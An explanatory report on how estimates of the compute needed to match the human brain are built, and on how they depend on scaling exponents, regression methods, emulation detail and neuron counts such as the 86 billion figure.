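# How Estimates of Brain-Equivalent AI Compute Depend on Scaling Exponents and Unit Conversions

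## What a brain-to-AI compute estimate is and how it is built

A brain-to-AI compute estimate is a figure for how much arithmetic a computer would have to do to match the human brain. Brains do not do arithmetic on stored numbers, so researchers cannot measure this amount directly. They start with quantities that anatomists and physiologists can count, such as brain cells and the pulses they send, and convert each quantity into the next until they reach operations per second. In this report, 1e15 means 10¹⁵, or a one followed by fifteen zeros, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

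### Why forecasters want the figure

The brain is the only known system that can do everything a human mind does, so it is a natural benchmark for predicting when machines will do the same. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil made well-known forecasts of when affordable hardware would match the brain's computing power. An obvious objection is that the hardware would also need software, which might be very hard to write.

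Later authors mostly defer to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a survey written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Carlsmith restates the objection for machine learning, where developers produce software by training a system, which means running it on data repeatedly and adjusting it as they go. The compute needed to train a system (training compute) can differ enormously from the compute needed to run the finished system (run-time compute). ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 1e10 operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 1e19, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, went through about 5 million games in training.

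Training consists largely of running the model, so a model that takes a lot of compute to run also takes a lot to train. A forecaster can therefore start with an estimate of the compute the brain uses as it runs, assume an AI model that needs the same amount to run, work out how much compute it would take to train, and estimate when somebody could afford it. Ajeya Cotra's training estimates use this method. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, an explainer on her forecast, says the approach treats compute as a key bottleneck to AI progress, which gives the forecaster something concrete to measure.

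The figure also has uses outside forecasting. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 1e15 operations per second per mind to estimate how many digital minds could exist, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) defines one "brain-equivalent" as 1e16. The same hardware therefore counts as ten times as many brains under the first convention as under the second.

### The basic terms

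A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. The adult human brain has about 86 billion of them, which most estimates round to 1e11. Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel down an outgoing fibre. The fibre branches and meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. A synaptic event is the arrival of one spike at one synapse, so a neuron that fires once every two seconds and has 1,000 outgoing synapses produces 30 spikes and 30,000 synaptic events per minute.

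A parameter is one adjustable number in an artificial neural network. It usually sets the strength of a connection, so parameters are often compared to synapses. A layer that connects each of 1,000 inputs to each of 1,000 outputs has a million parameters. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers stored as digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. Each parameter in that layer is used in one multiplication and one addition each time the layer runs, so one pass takes about two million FLOP.

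FLOP measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures its rate. Many errors in this literature come from confusing the two. The V100, which Carlsmith uses as an example of a then-current chip, can perform up to 1e14 FLOP/s. At full speed, it would take a ten-thousandth of a second to classify an image with ResNet-152 and about 28 hours to perform the 1e19 FLOP needed to train the model.

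The last term is the power law, a relationship of the form y = a·x^b. The exponent b determines how much y grows when x is multiplied by a given factor, and the prefactor a sets the overall level. If a = 2 and b = 0.5, then x = 100 gives y = 20 and x = 10,000 gives y = 200, so a hundredfold increase in x produces only a tenfold increase in y. With b = 1, y would also increase a hundredfold. Doubling a doubles y at every value of x but doesn't change the factor by which y grows. When both axes are logarithmic, the relationship is a straight line with slope b. Researchers use power laws in brain estimates to infer one biological quantity from another, such as the number of neurons from the weight of a brain.

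### The chain of conversions

Written out in full, the estimate looks like this:

brain size → neurons → synapses → synaptic events per second → FLOP/s → training FLOP

For humans the first link is optional, because anatomists have counted the neurons. It matters for other species and for comparisons across them. Carlsmith starts from the human count. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, 1e11 neurons give roughly 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. He takes the average neuron to fire between 0.1 and 1 times per second, and allows between 1 and 100 FLOP to reproduce what matters about each synaptic event. Multiplying all the low values, and then all the high ones, gives the two ends of his range:

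- 1e14 synapses × 0.1 events per second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s
- 1e15 synapses × 1 event per second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

One of the four orders of magnitude between these ends comes from the synapse count and one from the firing rate. The other two come from the allowance of FLOP per event, and that is a different sort of number. Better microscopes could narrow the first two. The allowance depends on how much of a synapse's behaviour a model has to keep, which is a judgement about what the brain is doing. (Carlsmith also has to pay for learning and for the decision each neuron makes about whether to fire. He thinks the same overall range plausibly covers both.)

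The final step converts the rate of computation into a total by multiplying it by the length of training. As an illustration, a model that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for 1e9 seconds, about 32 years, uses 1e24 FLOP. Changing the assumed training period by a factor of a thousand changes the total by the same factor, however good the neuroscience behind the rate.

Researchers can also take a shortcut that avoids counting cells and synaptic events. They pick a part of the brain whose job a computer program can already do, find how much compute the program uses, and scale up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. If a program running at 1e10 FLOP/s did the work of a thousandth of the brain, the whole brain would come out at 1e13 FLOP/s. The hard part is judging whether the program does the same work as that part of the brain, and what fraction of the brain's total work that part does.

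### Carlsmith's four methods and what he concluded

Carlsmith sorts the existing estimates into four methods. The mechanistic method estimates the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance on tasks. It usually follows the chain above as far as the FLOP/s figure. The functional method is the shortcut just described.

The limit method starts from a physical limit on erasing information. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits per second. This would cap the compute estimate if the brain's operations erased bits the way a computer's do, but they need not, and in principle a machine can compute a great deal while erasing very little. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that the true requirement lies above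 this region, in part because various experts he asked, though not all, expected it to lie well below.

The communication method uses the brain's capacity to move information as evidence of how much it can compute. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), a shorter summary of the survey, mentions two attempts. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, loosely compared the brain's internal traffic with that of a V100 chip and found the brain no better, which would suggest 1e14 FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts, a research group, treated each synaptic event as one step through a network and converted these steps to FLOP/s using the ratio found in eight supercomputers. Its estimate was 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s, at least a hundred times higher than Christiano's. Carlsmith had not vetted either estimate and put little weight on the method.

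Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method and finds it plausible that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required. These probabilities are his personal degrees of confidence, not experimental results. A philosopher by training, he consulted more than 30 experts, but warns that his way of finding them may have favoured people sympathetic to low numbers. He also reports no consensus in neuroscience or elsewhere.

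### Enough, necessary, or the cost of simulating the tissue

That conclusion depends on what "enough" means. A compute figure for the brain can mean at least three things, and authors often switch between them without saying so.

A brain-to-AI compute estimate can describe a sufficient amount, meaning a number of FLOP/s that would let a computer with the right program do whatever the brain does. Carlsmith estimates this amount. He compares the task to that of someone who wants to build a brick bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. By examining it, they might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but they would not learn the smallest number that would be enough, because they have studied one bridge and not the theory of bridges.

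That smallest number is the necessary amount, and the brain is a poor guide to it. The brain evolved from cells, with limited energy and without ever starting afresh, so a better design might do the same tasks with far less arithmetic. Christiano expected the gap to close for at least some tasks, where the brain's methods are near the best possible and use most of its resources. Carlsmith did not investigate whether he was right. A forecaster would like to know an amount in between, the amount needed by systems that people can find through training and engineering, because a very efficient program might exist that no training run would ever find.

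*Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023) reports Carlsmith as finding that 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s of computation occurs in the human brain. His survey estimates how much compute would be enough to match the brain, not how much occurs in it. He thinks 1e15 FLOP/s is probably enough and doubts that more than 1e21 will be needed. The paraphrase makes 1e15 a minimum, although his preferred range extends down to 1e13.

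The third meaning is the compute needed to simulate the tissue itself, cell by cell or molecule by molecule. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word "emulation" for a model that reproduces the brain's internal causes as well as its outputs. The compute required depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 whole brain emulation roadmap, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, is the best-known attempt to estimate it for different levels of detail. The roadmap multiplies the number of items to update by the FLOP per update and the updates per second. Some of its levels appear below; a "compartment" is a small segment of a neuron.

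| Level of detail | Items to update | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 1e13 connections | 1 | 1e2 | 1e15 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 1e15 connections | 10 | 1e3 | 1e18 |
| Metabolic chemicals in each compartment | 1e18 | 1e3 | 1e4 | 1e25 |
| Location and state of protein complexes | 1e21 | 1e3 | 1e6 | 1e30 |
| Single molecules | 1e25 | 1e3 | 1e15 | 1e43 |

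The factors in the second row multiply to 1e19, ten times the total that Sandberg and Bostrom printed, an error Carlsmith also noticed. The error is small compared with the spread of the table. Zanichelli and colleagues quote the roadmap's range as 1e15 to 1e30, fifteen orders of magnitude, excluding the single-molecule row.

Between the first row and the fourth, the estimate rises by fifteen orders of magnitude: eight from the number of items, three from the arithmetic per update, and four from the update rate. These differences all come from choices about what to include in the model, so a perfect count of synapses and spikes would not reduce them. Measurement error is small by comparison. The standard neuron count is uncertain by about 9%, and Carlsmith's ranges for synapses and firing rates each span a factor of ten, so together they account for two orders of magnitude.

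Experts have not settled which row is right. Carlsmith reports that participants in an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop placed the necessary level of detail somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolic chemicals, a range of seven orders of magnitude. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still list the question as unresolved. The choice of row greatly affects forecasts. On the more cautious of the roadmap's two hardware trends, a million dollars buys enough compute for the first row in 2023 and for the fourth in 2119.

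Estimates for much smaller brains show the same effect. *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"* (2018) estimates that emulating a fruit fly's brain would take 1e9 FLOP/s, counting only the traffic between neurons. Including the computation inside each neuron multiplies the figure by 1.2 million, to 1.2e15 FLOP/s. That is slightly more than Carlsmith thinks is probably enough to match a human.

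## How an error in a scaling exponent grows with the distance extrapolated

An estimate for a fruit fly or a mouse helps a forecaster only if it can be scaled up to a human, which usually means assuming a power law. A small error in the exponent has little effect over a short extrapolation, but the effect becomes large as the distance grows.

### The rule

Suppose a researcher has a figure y₀ for an animal with x₀ neurons. It might be the animal's number of synapses, or the FLOP/s needed to do what its brain does. To get the figure y for an animal with x neurons, the researcher writes the power law relative to the known animal:

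y = y₀·(x/x₀)^b

Taking logarithms to base 10 turns this into

log₁₀ y = log₁₀ y₀ + b·log₁₀(x/x₀)

where log₁₀(x/x₀) is the number of orders of magnitude between the two animals. If the true exponent is b and the researcher uses b + Δb, the answer shifts by

Δ(log₁₀ y) = Δb·log₁₀(x/x₀)

which makes y wrong by a factor of (x/x₀)^Δb. The distance multiplies the error.

Unlike an error in the exponent, an error in one of the other inputs changes the estimate by the same factor whether the extrapolation starts from a chimpanzee or a worm. If y₀ is double its true value, y doubles too. If x is double its true value, y is too high by a factor of 2^b, which is about 1.7 when b is 0.75.

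A mouse has about 7e7 neurons and a human 8.6e10, a gap of 3.1 orders of magnitude. Across that gap, an exponent error of 0.1 shifts log₁₀ y by 0.31, which changes y by a factor of 2. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, 8.5 orders of magnitude fewer than a human, so the same error changes y by a factor of 7. The table gives the factor for other exponent errors and includes a hypothetical animal with a tenth as many neurons as a human.

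| Starting animal | Orders of magnitude to a human | Δb = 0.05 | Δb = 0.1 | Δb = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6e9 neurons | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Mouse, 7e7 neurons | 3.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4.1 |
| *C. elegans*, 302 neurons | 8.5 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 49 |

So it pays to start from the nearest animal available. Carlsmith's human neuron count avoids the error altogether.

### How well anyone knows an exponent

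Whether 0.1 is a realistic error depends on how researchers estimate exponents. They plot the logarithms of two quantities for many species, fit a straight line and take its slope as the exponent. The best-studied example is brain mass against body mass in mammals. Biologists have been fitting this relationship since the 1890s and have far more data on it than on neurons or synapses.

Debate over how brain mass scales with body mass has centered on two exponents. The exponent should be 2/3 if brain mass is proportional to the body's surface area, or 3/4 if it is proportional to resting energy use, which is usually taken to rise as the 3/4 power of body mass. In an extrapolation from a 20-gram mouse to a 5-tonne elephant, the choice of exponent changes the elephant's predicted brain mass by a factor of 2.8.

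In *The allometry of brain size in mammals*, Burger, George and colleagues (2018) seemed to have enough data to settle the exponent. (Allometry is the study of how an organism's features change with its size.) They collected brain and body masses for 1,552 species and found an exponent of 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.742 to 0.758, which excludes 2/3. The formula in their preprint has an exponent of 2.34, which must be a misprint. That value shows how much the exponent matters, because it would give a 65-kilogram person a brain weighing 10,000 tonnes.

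The same team then analysed the data with a method that accounts for species being related to one another, and the slope fell to 0.57. The two slopes differ by 0.18, more than twenty times the margin of error on the first. A confidence interval measures how precisely one method estimates the slope and does not cover differences between reasonable methods. An error of 0.18 would make an extrapolation to humans wrong by a factor of 3.6 if it started from the mouse, and by a factor of 33 if it started from the worm.

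### Which line to fit

Even before anyone worries about relatives, there is more than one way to draw a line through a cloud of points. Ordinary least squares, the standard method, finds the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. Reduced major axis regression, also called standardised major axis, treats the two variables alike. With s_X and s_Y for the standard deviations of the logged variables and r for their correlation, the slopes for a rising line are:

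- ordinary least squares: r·s_Y/s_X
- reduced major axis: s_Y/s_X

Ordinary least squares therefore always gives a flatter line than reduced major axis regression, unless the points fall exactly on a line. *Only Half Right*, a study of size differences between male and female birds, uses this relation to argue that the choice of method hardly matters when r is close to 1. With an r² of 0.9, a least-squares slope of 0.75 becomes a reduced-major-axis slope of 0.79.

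An exponent fitted to predict brain mass from neuron count can't simply be inverted to predict neuron count from mass. Regressing logged mass on logged neurons gives a slope of r·s_Y/s_X, where r is the correlation and s_Y and s_X are the standard deviations of logged mass and logged neurons. Swapping the variables gives r·s_X/s_Y. The product of the two slopes is r², so they are reciprocals only if the correlation is perfect. Suppose logged mass has a standard deviation of 1.2, logged neurons 1.0, and r is 0.95. Mass then rises as neurons to the power 1.14, and neurons rise as mass to the power 0.79. Inverting the first equation instead gives an exponent of 1/1.14, or 0.88, for neurons. Over three orders of magnitude of brain mass, that error inflates the estimated neuron count by a factor of 1.8.

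Because of regression to the mean, the best line for predicting one variable from another differs from the best line for predicting in reverse. Warton, Wright and colleagues (2006), in *Bivariate line-fitting methods for allometry*, illustrate this with Francis Galton's data on height. Very tall parents tend to have tall children, but the children are on average only about two-thirds as far from the mean. A line that predicts children's heights from their parents' heights has to be flat enough to allow for this. A line that predicts parents' heights from their children's also has to be flattened, but in a different direction.

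Warton and colleagues conclude that the right method depends on the purpose. They recommend ordinary least squares for predicting y from x, and one of the symmetrical methods for testing whether a slope is 2/3 or 3/4, which requires a line that summarises how the two quantities vary together. Most brain-to-compute work predicts one quantity from another, so on this advice it needs least squares, with the quantity being predicted as y.

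Dunbar (2026), in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, disagrees and recommends the reduced major axis whenever r² is below 0.95, because least squares then underestimates the slope. That rule is too broad. *Pitfalls and Possibilities in the Analysis of Biomass Allocation Patterns in Plants* cites simulations in which the reduced major axis is biased and least squares is more accurate when y has much more random variation than x. More careful measurement can't settle which method to use for brains, because, as Warton and colleagues point out, it is correct to say either that humans have large brains for their bodies or that they have small bodies for their brains.

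Measurement error is a separate problem. Errors in x spread the points out sideways and so flatten the least-squares slope. If the true values of X have variance s_X² and the errors have variance s_e², the expected slope is

b·s_X²/(s_X² + s_e²)

Body mass is hard to estimate for a whole species because it varies between populations, by up to 50% according to Dunbar. Errors in these estimates lower the fitted slope, and the effect is larger when the species span a narrower range of sizes. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 in log₁₀ units, about 26%, and the true slope is 0.75. Across all mammals, where logged body mass might have a standard deviation of 1.5, the fitted slope would barely change. Within a group of similar-sized species with a standard deviation of 0.3, it would drop to 0.68.

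A slope flattened by measurement error is still the right one for predicting from body masses measured with similar error. It is misleading when compared with a theory, or when applied to a species whose body mass is known much more accurately than the rest.

### Relatives and hidden groups

Standard regression treats each species as independent evidence. *Problems of allometric scaling analysis* (Martin and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of apes, which one classification divides into 14 species of gibbon and only six of great ape. Gibbons are much alike, so a line fitted to all 20 points mostly reflects gibbons, and counting them as 14 separate results overstates the evidence.

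One remedy is to analyze differences between related species instead of each species' own values. The researcher plots each pair's difference in logged brain mass against its difference in logged body mass, then repeats this with averages further down the family tree. Another remedy is phylogenetic regression, which gives less independent weight to species that share more evolutionary history. Burger and colleagues used it to get their exponent of 0.57. In an earlier analysis that Martin and colleagues discuss, using differences lowered the brain exponent from 0.75 to 0.69 but left the exponent for metabolic rate at 0.75.

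Martin and colleagues think the correction may have caused the drop. Close relatives tend to have similar body masses, so other influences on brain size can outweigh the effect of the small differences in body mass. Martin also picked one species at random from each taxonomic order, a large group such as rodents, bats or primates. These groups separated 60 to 90 million years ago, so their shared history should matter little. Repeated draws gave an average exponent close to 0.75. Burger and colleagues likewise found about 0.75 when they used one median value per order, family or genus.

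The two results are compatible. Within single orders, Burger and colleagues found slopes from 0.24 in bandicoots and their relatives to 0.81 in bats, with a median of 0.64. Brain mass rises less steeply with body mass among close relatives than between distant groups, and phylogenetic regression gives more weight to the pattern among close relatives. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution*, which uses this method, estimates a slope of 0.56 within primates, with a range of 0.50 to 0.62, which excludes both famous exponents. The slope a forecaster needs depends on whether the starting animal is a monkey or a mouse.

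Reading a prediction straight off a phylogenetic line is a mistake, however. At 5 tonnes, the ordinary line of Burger and colleagues gives a brain of 5.8 kilograms and their phylogenetic line gives 1.0 kilogram. Gardner, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Phylogenetically informed predictions outperform predictive equations in real and simulated data*, explain that using the equation alone amounts to assuming that the species has an average position in the tree. The full method also adjusts the prediction according to how far the species' relatives lie above or below the line. In simulations with 100 living species, the variance of its errors was 4 to 4.7 times smaller than with either the ordinary or the phylogenetic equation.

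They also tried it on *Tyrannosaurus rex*, estimating the number of neurons in its forebrain from its brain size. Ordinary regression gave 771 million, the phylogenetic equation 422 million and the full method 378 million. Choosing between the line for birds and the line for other reptiles made an even larger difference.

That last choice is an example of a hidden group, and hidden groups can distort an exponent as well as a level. Martin and colleagues fitted a single line to the length of pregnancy in 429 placental mammals and found an exponent of 0.26. Species with helpless newborns have shorter pregnancies than those with well-developed newborns, and when they fitted the two groups separately, the exponents were 0.18 and 0.13. Pooling the groups therefore raised the exponent, although Dunbar writes that pooling such groups will inevitably lower it. The direction depends on whether the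 group with higher values at a given size also contains the larger animals. Rodents and primates form two such groups for neurons per gram of brain.

### A curve instead of a line

All of these methods share the assumption that the true relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, tested it on 1,504 mammal species by adding a squared term:

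log(brain) = a + b·log(body) + c·(log(body))²

If c is zero, this is an ordinary power law. They found a negative c, so the slope gets shallower as animals get larger. Brain mass changes about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. They then compared the single curve with a model with a separate straight line for each of ten mammal groups. The curve fit better, with a Bayes factor (a measure of relative support) of 156, on a scale where they count anything above 2 as evidence.

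A single curve would explain much of the earlier disagreement about the exponent. Straight lines fitted to groups of larger animals tended to have shallower slopes (the correlation between slope and average body mass was −0.63), as expected if each line is a short piece of the same curve. Researchers who sampled different ranges of body mass would then find different exponents even if they all calculated correctly.

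Baker, Barton and Venditti (2025), in *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon*, extended the analysis to 4,679 species, from insects to whales, and again found that one curve fitted better than separate lines. Their c is −0.014 in base-10 logarithms, so the slope falls by 0.028 with each tenfold increase in body mass. Extending a straight line from one body mass, using the correct slope there, gives an error in log₁₀ y of 0.014·L² after L orders of magnitude. The error from a wrong exponent grows only in proportion to L. Ignoring the curvature makes the prediction too high by a factor of 1.3 after three orders of magnitude and 3.2 after six.

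The sperm whale is an example of this effect. A straight line predicts a brain of about 12 kilograms, and the curve predicts about 7. The observed mass is about 7.8 kilograms.

The reason the relationship curves is less clear. Baker and colleagues studied 376 vertebrate species, each with measurements from at least ten individuals. Within a species, larger individuals tend to have larger brains, but the slope of this relationship is shallower in larger species. Once they accounted for this, they no longer found curvature between species. However, among species with positive slopes, body mass accounts for only about 4% of the variation in slope.

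The dispute has not ended. Smaers and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of mammalian brain size*, used both fossil and living species and concluded that the slope had shifted at major transitions in mammalian evolution. Venditti and colleagues argue that fitting straight lines to a curved relationship produces such apparent shifts. Two years after their paper, Dunbar still treats mammal groups as having their own slopes.

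On the evidence so far, an exponent of 3/4 is a good straight-line summary of a broad sample of mammals. The case for it as a law of nature is weaker. Martin and colleagues note that metabolic rate varies only about fourfold among mammals of a given body size while brain size varies 25-fold, so metabolism can't account for most of the differences in brain size. When Venditti and colleagues added metabolic rates for 572 species to their model, the relationship was still curved. The 2/3 exponent does no better, since phylogenetic slopes tend to fall below it and broad averages above it. The single curve describes living mammals better than either exponent, but that doesn't justify extrapolating it. Venditti and colleagues also tried curves that level off, and their predictions were almost identical within the range of the data. Beyond that range the predictions would diverge, and a forecaster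 could not use the data to choose between them.

### From a fitted line to one brain

Suppose that the straight line is right after all, and that the species really are independent. There is still a difference between knowing where the line runs and knowing where one species lies. The standard formula for a prediction interval, the range that should contain a new species with a stated probability, is

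log₁₀ ŷ ± t·s·√(1 + 1/n + (X − X̄)²/S)

Here ŷ is the value on the fitted line and X is log₁₀ x for the new species. The average X of the n species in the data is X̄, and S is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The typical scatter of species around the line, in log₁₀ units, is s. The multiplier t is about 2 for a 95% interval.

The 1 under the root represents the new species' own departure from the line, and the 1/n represents uncertainty about the line's overall level. The last term applies the rule for exponents again, multiplying the standard error of the slope, s/√S, by the distance from X̄. The formula measures distance from X̄, the centre of the data, because a fitted line has no single starting animal.

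A confidence interval for the line uses the same formula without the 1. Take a fit to 20 species whose logged sizes have a standard deviation of 1, with a scatter s of 0.15. Most of the species will then lie within two orders of magnitude of the centre. The 95% intervals, as factors above and below the line, are:

| Orders of magnitude from the centre | Confidence interval for the line | Prediction interval for one species |
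|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 3.5 |

Adding more species can make the confidence interval around a fitted line very narrow, but individual species will still lie above or below the line. The line that Burger and colleagues fitted to 1,552 mammals predicts a brain of about 220 grams for a 65-kilogram animal, and the uncertainty in its slope would change that by less than 10%. The human brain, which matters most for these estimates, makes up about 2% of body mass, or 1.3 kilograms at that weight, which is about six times the prediction.

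Even the prediction interval is only a lower bound on the uncertainty, because the formula leaves out the chance that the relationship is curved or that the species belongs to a different group. Gardner and colleagues show that prediction intervals should also widen as a species' own branch of the family tree gets longer, because the species has had more time to diverge from its relatives. *T. rex* has a very long branch, and the 95% interval for its forebrain runs from about 100 million to 1.3 billion neurons.

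The last step is to convert the prediction back from logarithms. If species scatter evenly above and below the line on a logarithmic scale, the converted value is the median, because half of the species still lie above it. The mean is higher. For example, if one species has ten times the predicted value and another has a tenth of it, their logarithms average to the logarithm of the prediction, but their actual values average about five times the prediction.

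When the scatter follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is the median multiplied by exp(σ²/2), where σ is the scatter in natural logarithms. Ecologists routinely use this correction; *Aboveground Allometric Models for Freeze-Affected Black Mangroves* applies it to estimates of plant mass. Scatter measured in base-10 logarithms must first be multiplied by 2.303 to get σ. A base-10 scatter of 0.3, or a factor of two, puts the mean 27% above the median, but skipping the conversion gives a correction of only 5%.

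People usually want the median for a best guess about a single brain. The mean is the right figure for the total across many brains, or for the expected cost of a project whose size is uncertain. With a scatter of one order of magnitude, the mean is 14 times the median, so two forecasters using the same fitted line can report figures more than tenfold apart.

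## From brain mass or volume to a count of neurons

The first step is to convert the size of a brain into a number of neurons. Brain tissue is about 4% denser than water, so its volume in cubic centimetres nearly equals its mass in grams, and a researcher can start from either. The conversion is difficult because the number of neurons per gram differs by a factor of more than 70 between parts of the same human brain.

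For decades textbooks said the human brain has 100 billion neurons. Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes an informal 2007 survey of senior neuroscientists. Most believed the number of cells in the human brain was already known, but none could name an original source. She knew of no direct count of a whole human brain before 2009.

### Counting neurons in dissolved tissue

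The older approach, stereology, counts cells in small volumes sampled from slices of tissue and scales up to the whole. Many researchers regard it as the gold standard, but it needs many samples when the density of neurons varies so much from place to place. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, neuroscientists in Rio de Janeiro, published an alternative called the isotropic fractionator, which removes the unevenness by breaking down the tissue. Each brain cell has one nucleus, so a researcher can free the nuclei, mix them evenly into a liquid, count those in a few drops, and multiply to estimate the total.

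Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues (2009), in *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells make the human brain*, applied the method to people. It took them four to six weeks per brain, in these steps:

1. They preserved the brain in a formaldehyde solution and cut it into the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum (the densely folded structure at the back of the skull) and the rest.
2. They ground each piece in detergent, which dissolves the cell membranes and leaves the nuclei whole.
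3. They added a dye that makes DNA glow, shook the liquid until the nuclei were evenly spread, and counted the nuclei in a tiny measured volume under a microscope. The density of nuclei times the total volume of liquid gave the number of cells.
4. They added an antibody that sticks to NeuN, a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what fraction carried it.
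5. They multiplied the number of cells by that fraction to get the number of neurons, and added up the pieces.

Suppose a piece of tissue ends up as 100 millilitres of liquid, and a sample of a ten-thousandth of a millilitre, or one millionth of the liquid, contains 150 nuclei. The whole piece has 150 million cells. If 250 of 500 nuclei carry the neuron label, 75 million of the cells are neurons.

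Counting so small a sample adds some random error. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent version of the protocol, which uses four drops per piece, with 60 to 300 nuclei in each drop. The standard deviation between drops was typically below 10% of the average, so the average of four drops typically has an error of up to about 5%. Checking 500 nuclei to see which are neurons adds a second error of 4.5% if half of them are. The two errors combine to about 7% for one piece, and because they are random, they mostly cancel over dozens of pieces.

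The labelling step is less precise where neurons are rare. In the whale's cortex, only one cell in 43 was a neuron, so a sample of 500 nuclei would contain about 12 neurons, and that number would vary by 29% between samples by chance. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues divided the cortex of one hemisphere into 148 blocks, which would reduce the random error to 2 or 3%.

Other errors push the count in the same direction every time, so measuring more pieces doesn't remove them. If the researcher reads the volume of liquid 3% too high, the count is 3% too high. Nuclei that break in the grinder are not counted. A brain that spends too long in preservative stops responding to the antibody, and Azevedo and colleagues considered a 48-hour limit critical. They also left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the people removing the brains had not cut it at a consistent level.

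The antibody misses some neurons, including Purkinje cells, the large output cells of the cerebellum. Azevedo and colleagues argue that these are too few to matter. The method is also known to miss some neurons in the brainstem and other deep structures. By a rough check using their counts, the human total would rise by only 9% even if every unlabelled cell in those regions were a neuron.

The two counting methods can still give very different results for a large brain. Stereologists had estimated 12.8 billion neurons in the minke whale's cortex, while Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues counted 3.2 billion. They attribute the higher figure to too few samples. That is plausible, but Herculano-Houzel is one of them, and they examined only one whale. Its brain had also spent 72 hours in preservative, well past the earlier limit. However, they used a different antibody, and it labelled plenty of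 neurons in the cerebellum. A forecaster who uses a whale or an elephant as a data point should treat the cortical count as uncertain by a factor of several.

### The 86 billion figure and its critics

Azevedo and colleagues counted the brains of four men, who had died aged 50, 51, 54 and 71 of causes unrelated to the brain and without cognitive impairment. The average was 86.1 billion neurons, with a standard deviation of 8.1 billion, and about as many other cells. The neurons are very unevenly distributed:

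| Part of the brain | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% | 13 million |
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69.0 billion | 80% | 450 million |
| Rest of the brain | 118 g | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 6 million |

The 8.1 billion, about 9% of the total, measures how much the four men differed from one another, though people often read it as the margin of error on the human average. It may also understate how much the population varies. Azevedo and colleagues write that they kept the 71-year-old's brain in the sample because its counts resembled those of the others, and choosing data by their result makes a sample look more uniform than the population.

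In *Eighty-six billion and counting* (2024), the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely calculated the uncertainty in an average neuron count taken from four brains. He asked for the individual counts but got no answer, so he reconstructed them from the published average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. The lowest and highest counts were 78.8 and 95.4 billion, which meant the middle two could only be 79.7 and 90.3 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average of n brains is the sample average plus or minus t·s/√n, where s is the standard deviation. With four brains t is 3.18, so the margin is 3.18 × 8.1/2, or about 13 billion. The 95% confidence interval for the average in healthy men is therefore 73 to 99 billion.

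He then compared the men's counts with the only other whole-brain counts he could find, which Lent's group made with the same method in 2013. Five women aged 71 to 84 without cognitive impairment averaged 67 billion neurons, with an interval from 61 to 73 billion. The highest count among the women, 72 billion, is below the lowest among the men. Pooling all nine brains gives an average of 76 billion and an interval from about 67 to 85 billion, which just excludes 86 billion. But pooling assumes that the nine brains belong to one population and were measured the same way, and nobody knows whether that is true.

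Goriely considers the possible explanations and finds none convincing. The men's brains were 17% heavier on average, and scaling the women's count in proportion would give 79 billion. Among the women, however, heavier brains did not have more neurons. The lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, while the heaviest weighed 1,403 grams and had 63 billion. Age is also a poor explanation, since researchers now think the cortex loses very few neurons in normal ageing. He also allows that the two groups may have made different systematic errors, for example in where they cut. He concludes that nobody knows how many neurons the human brain has.

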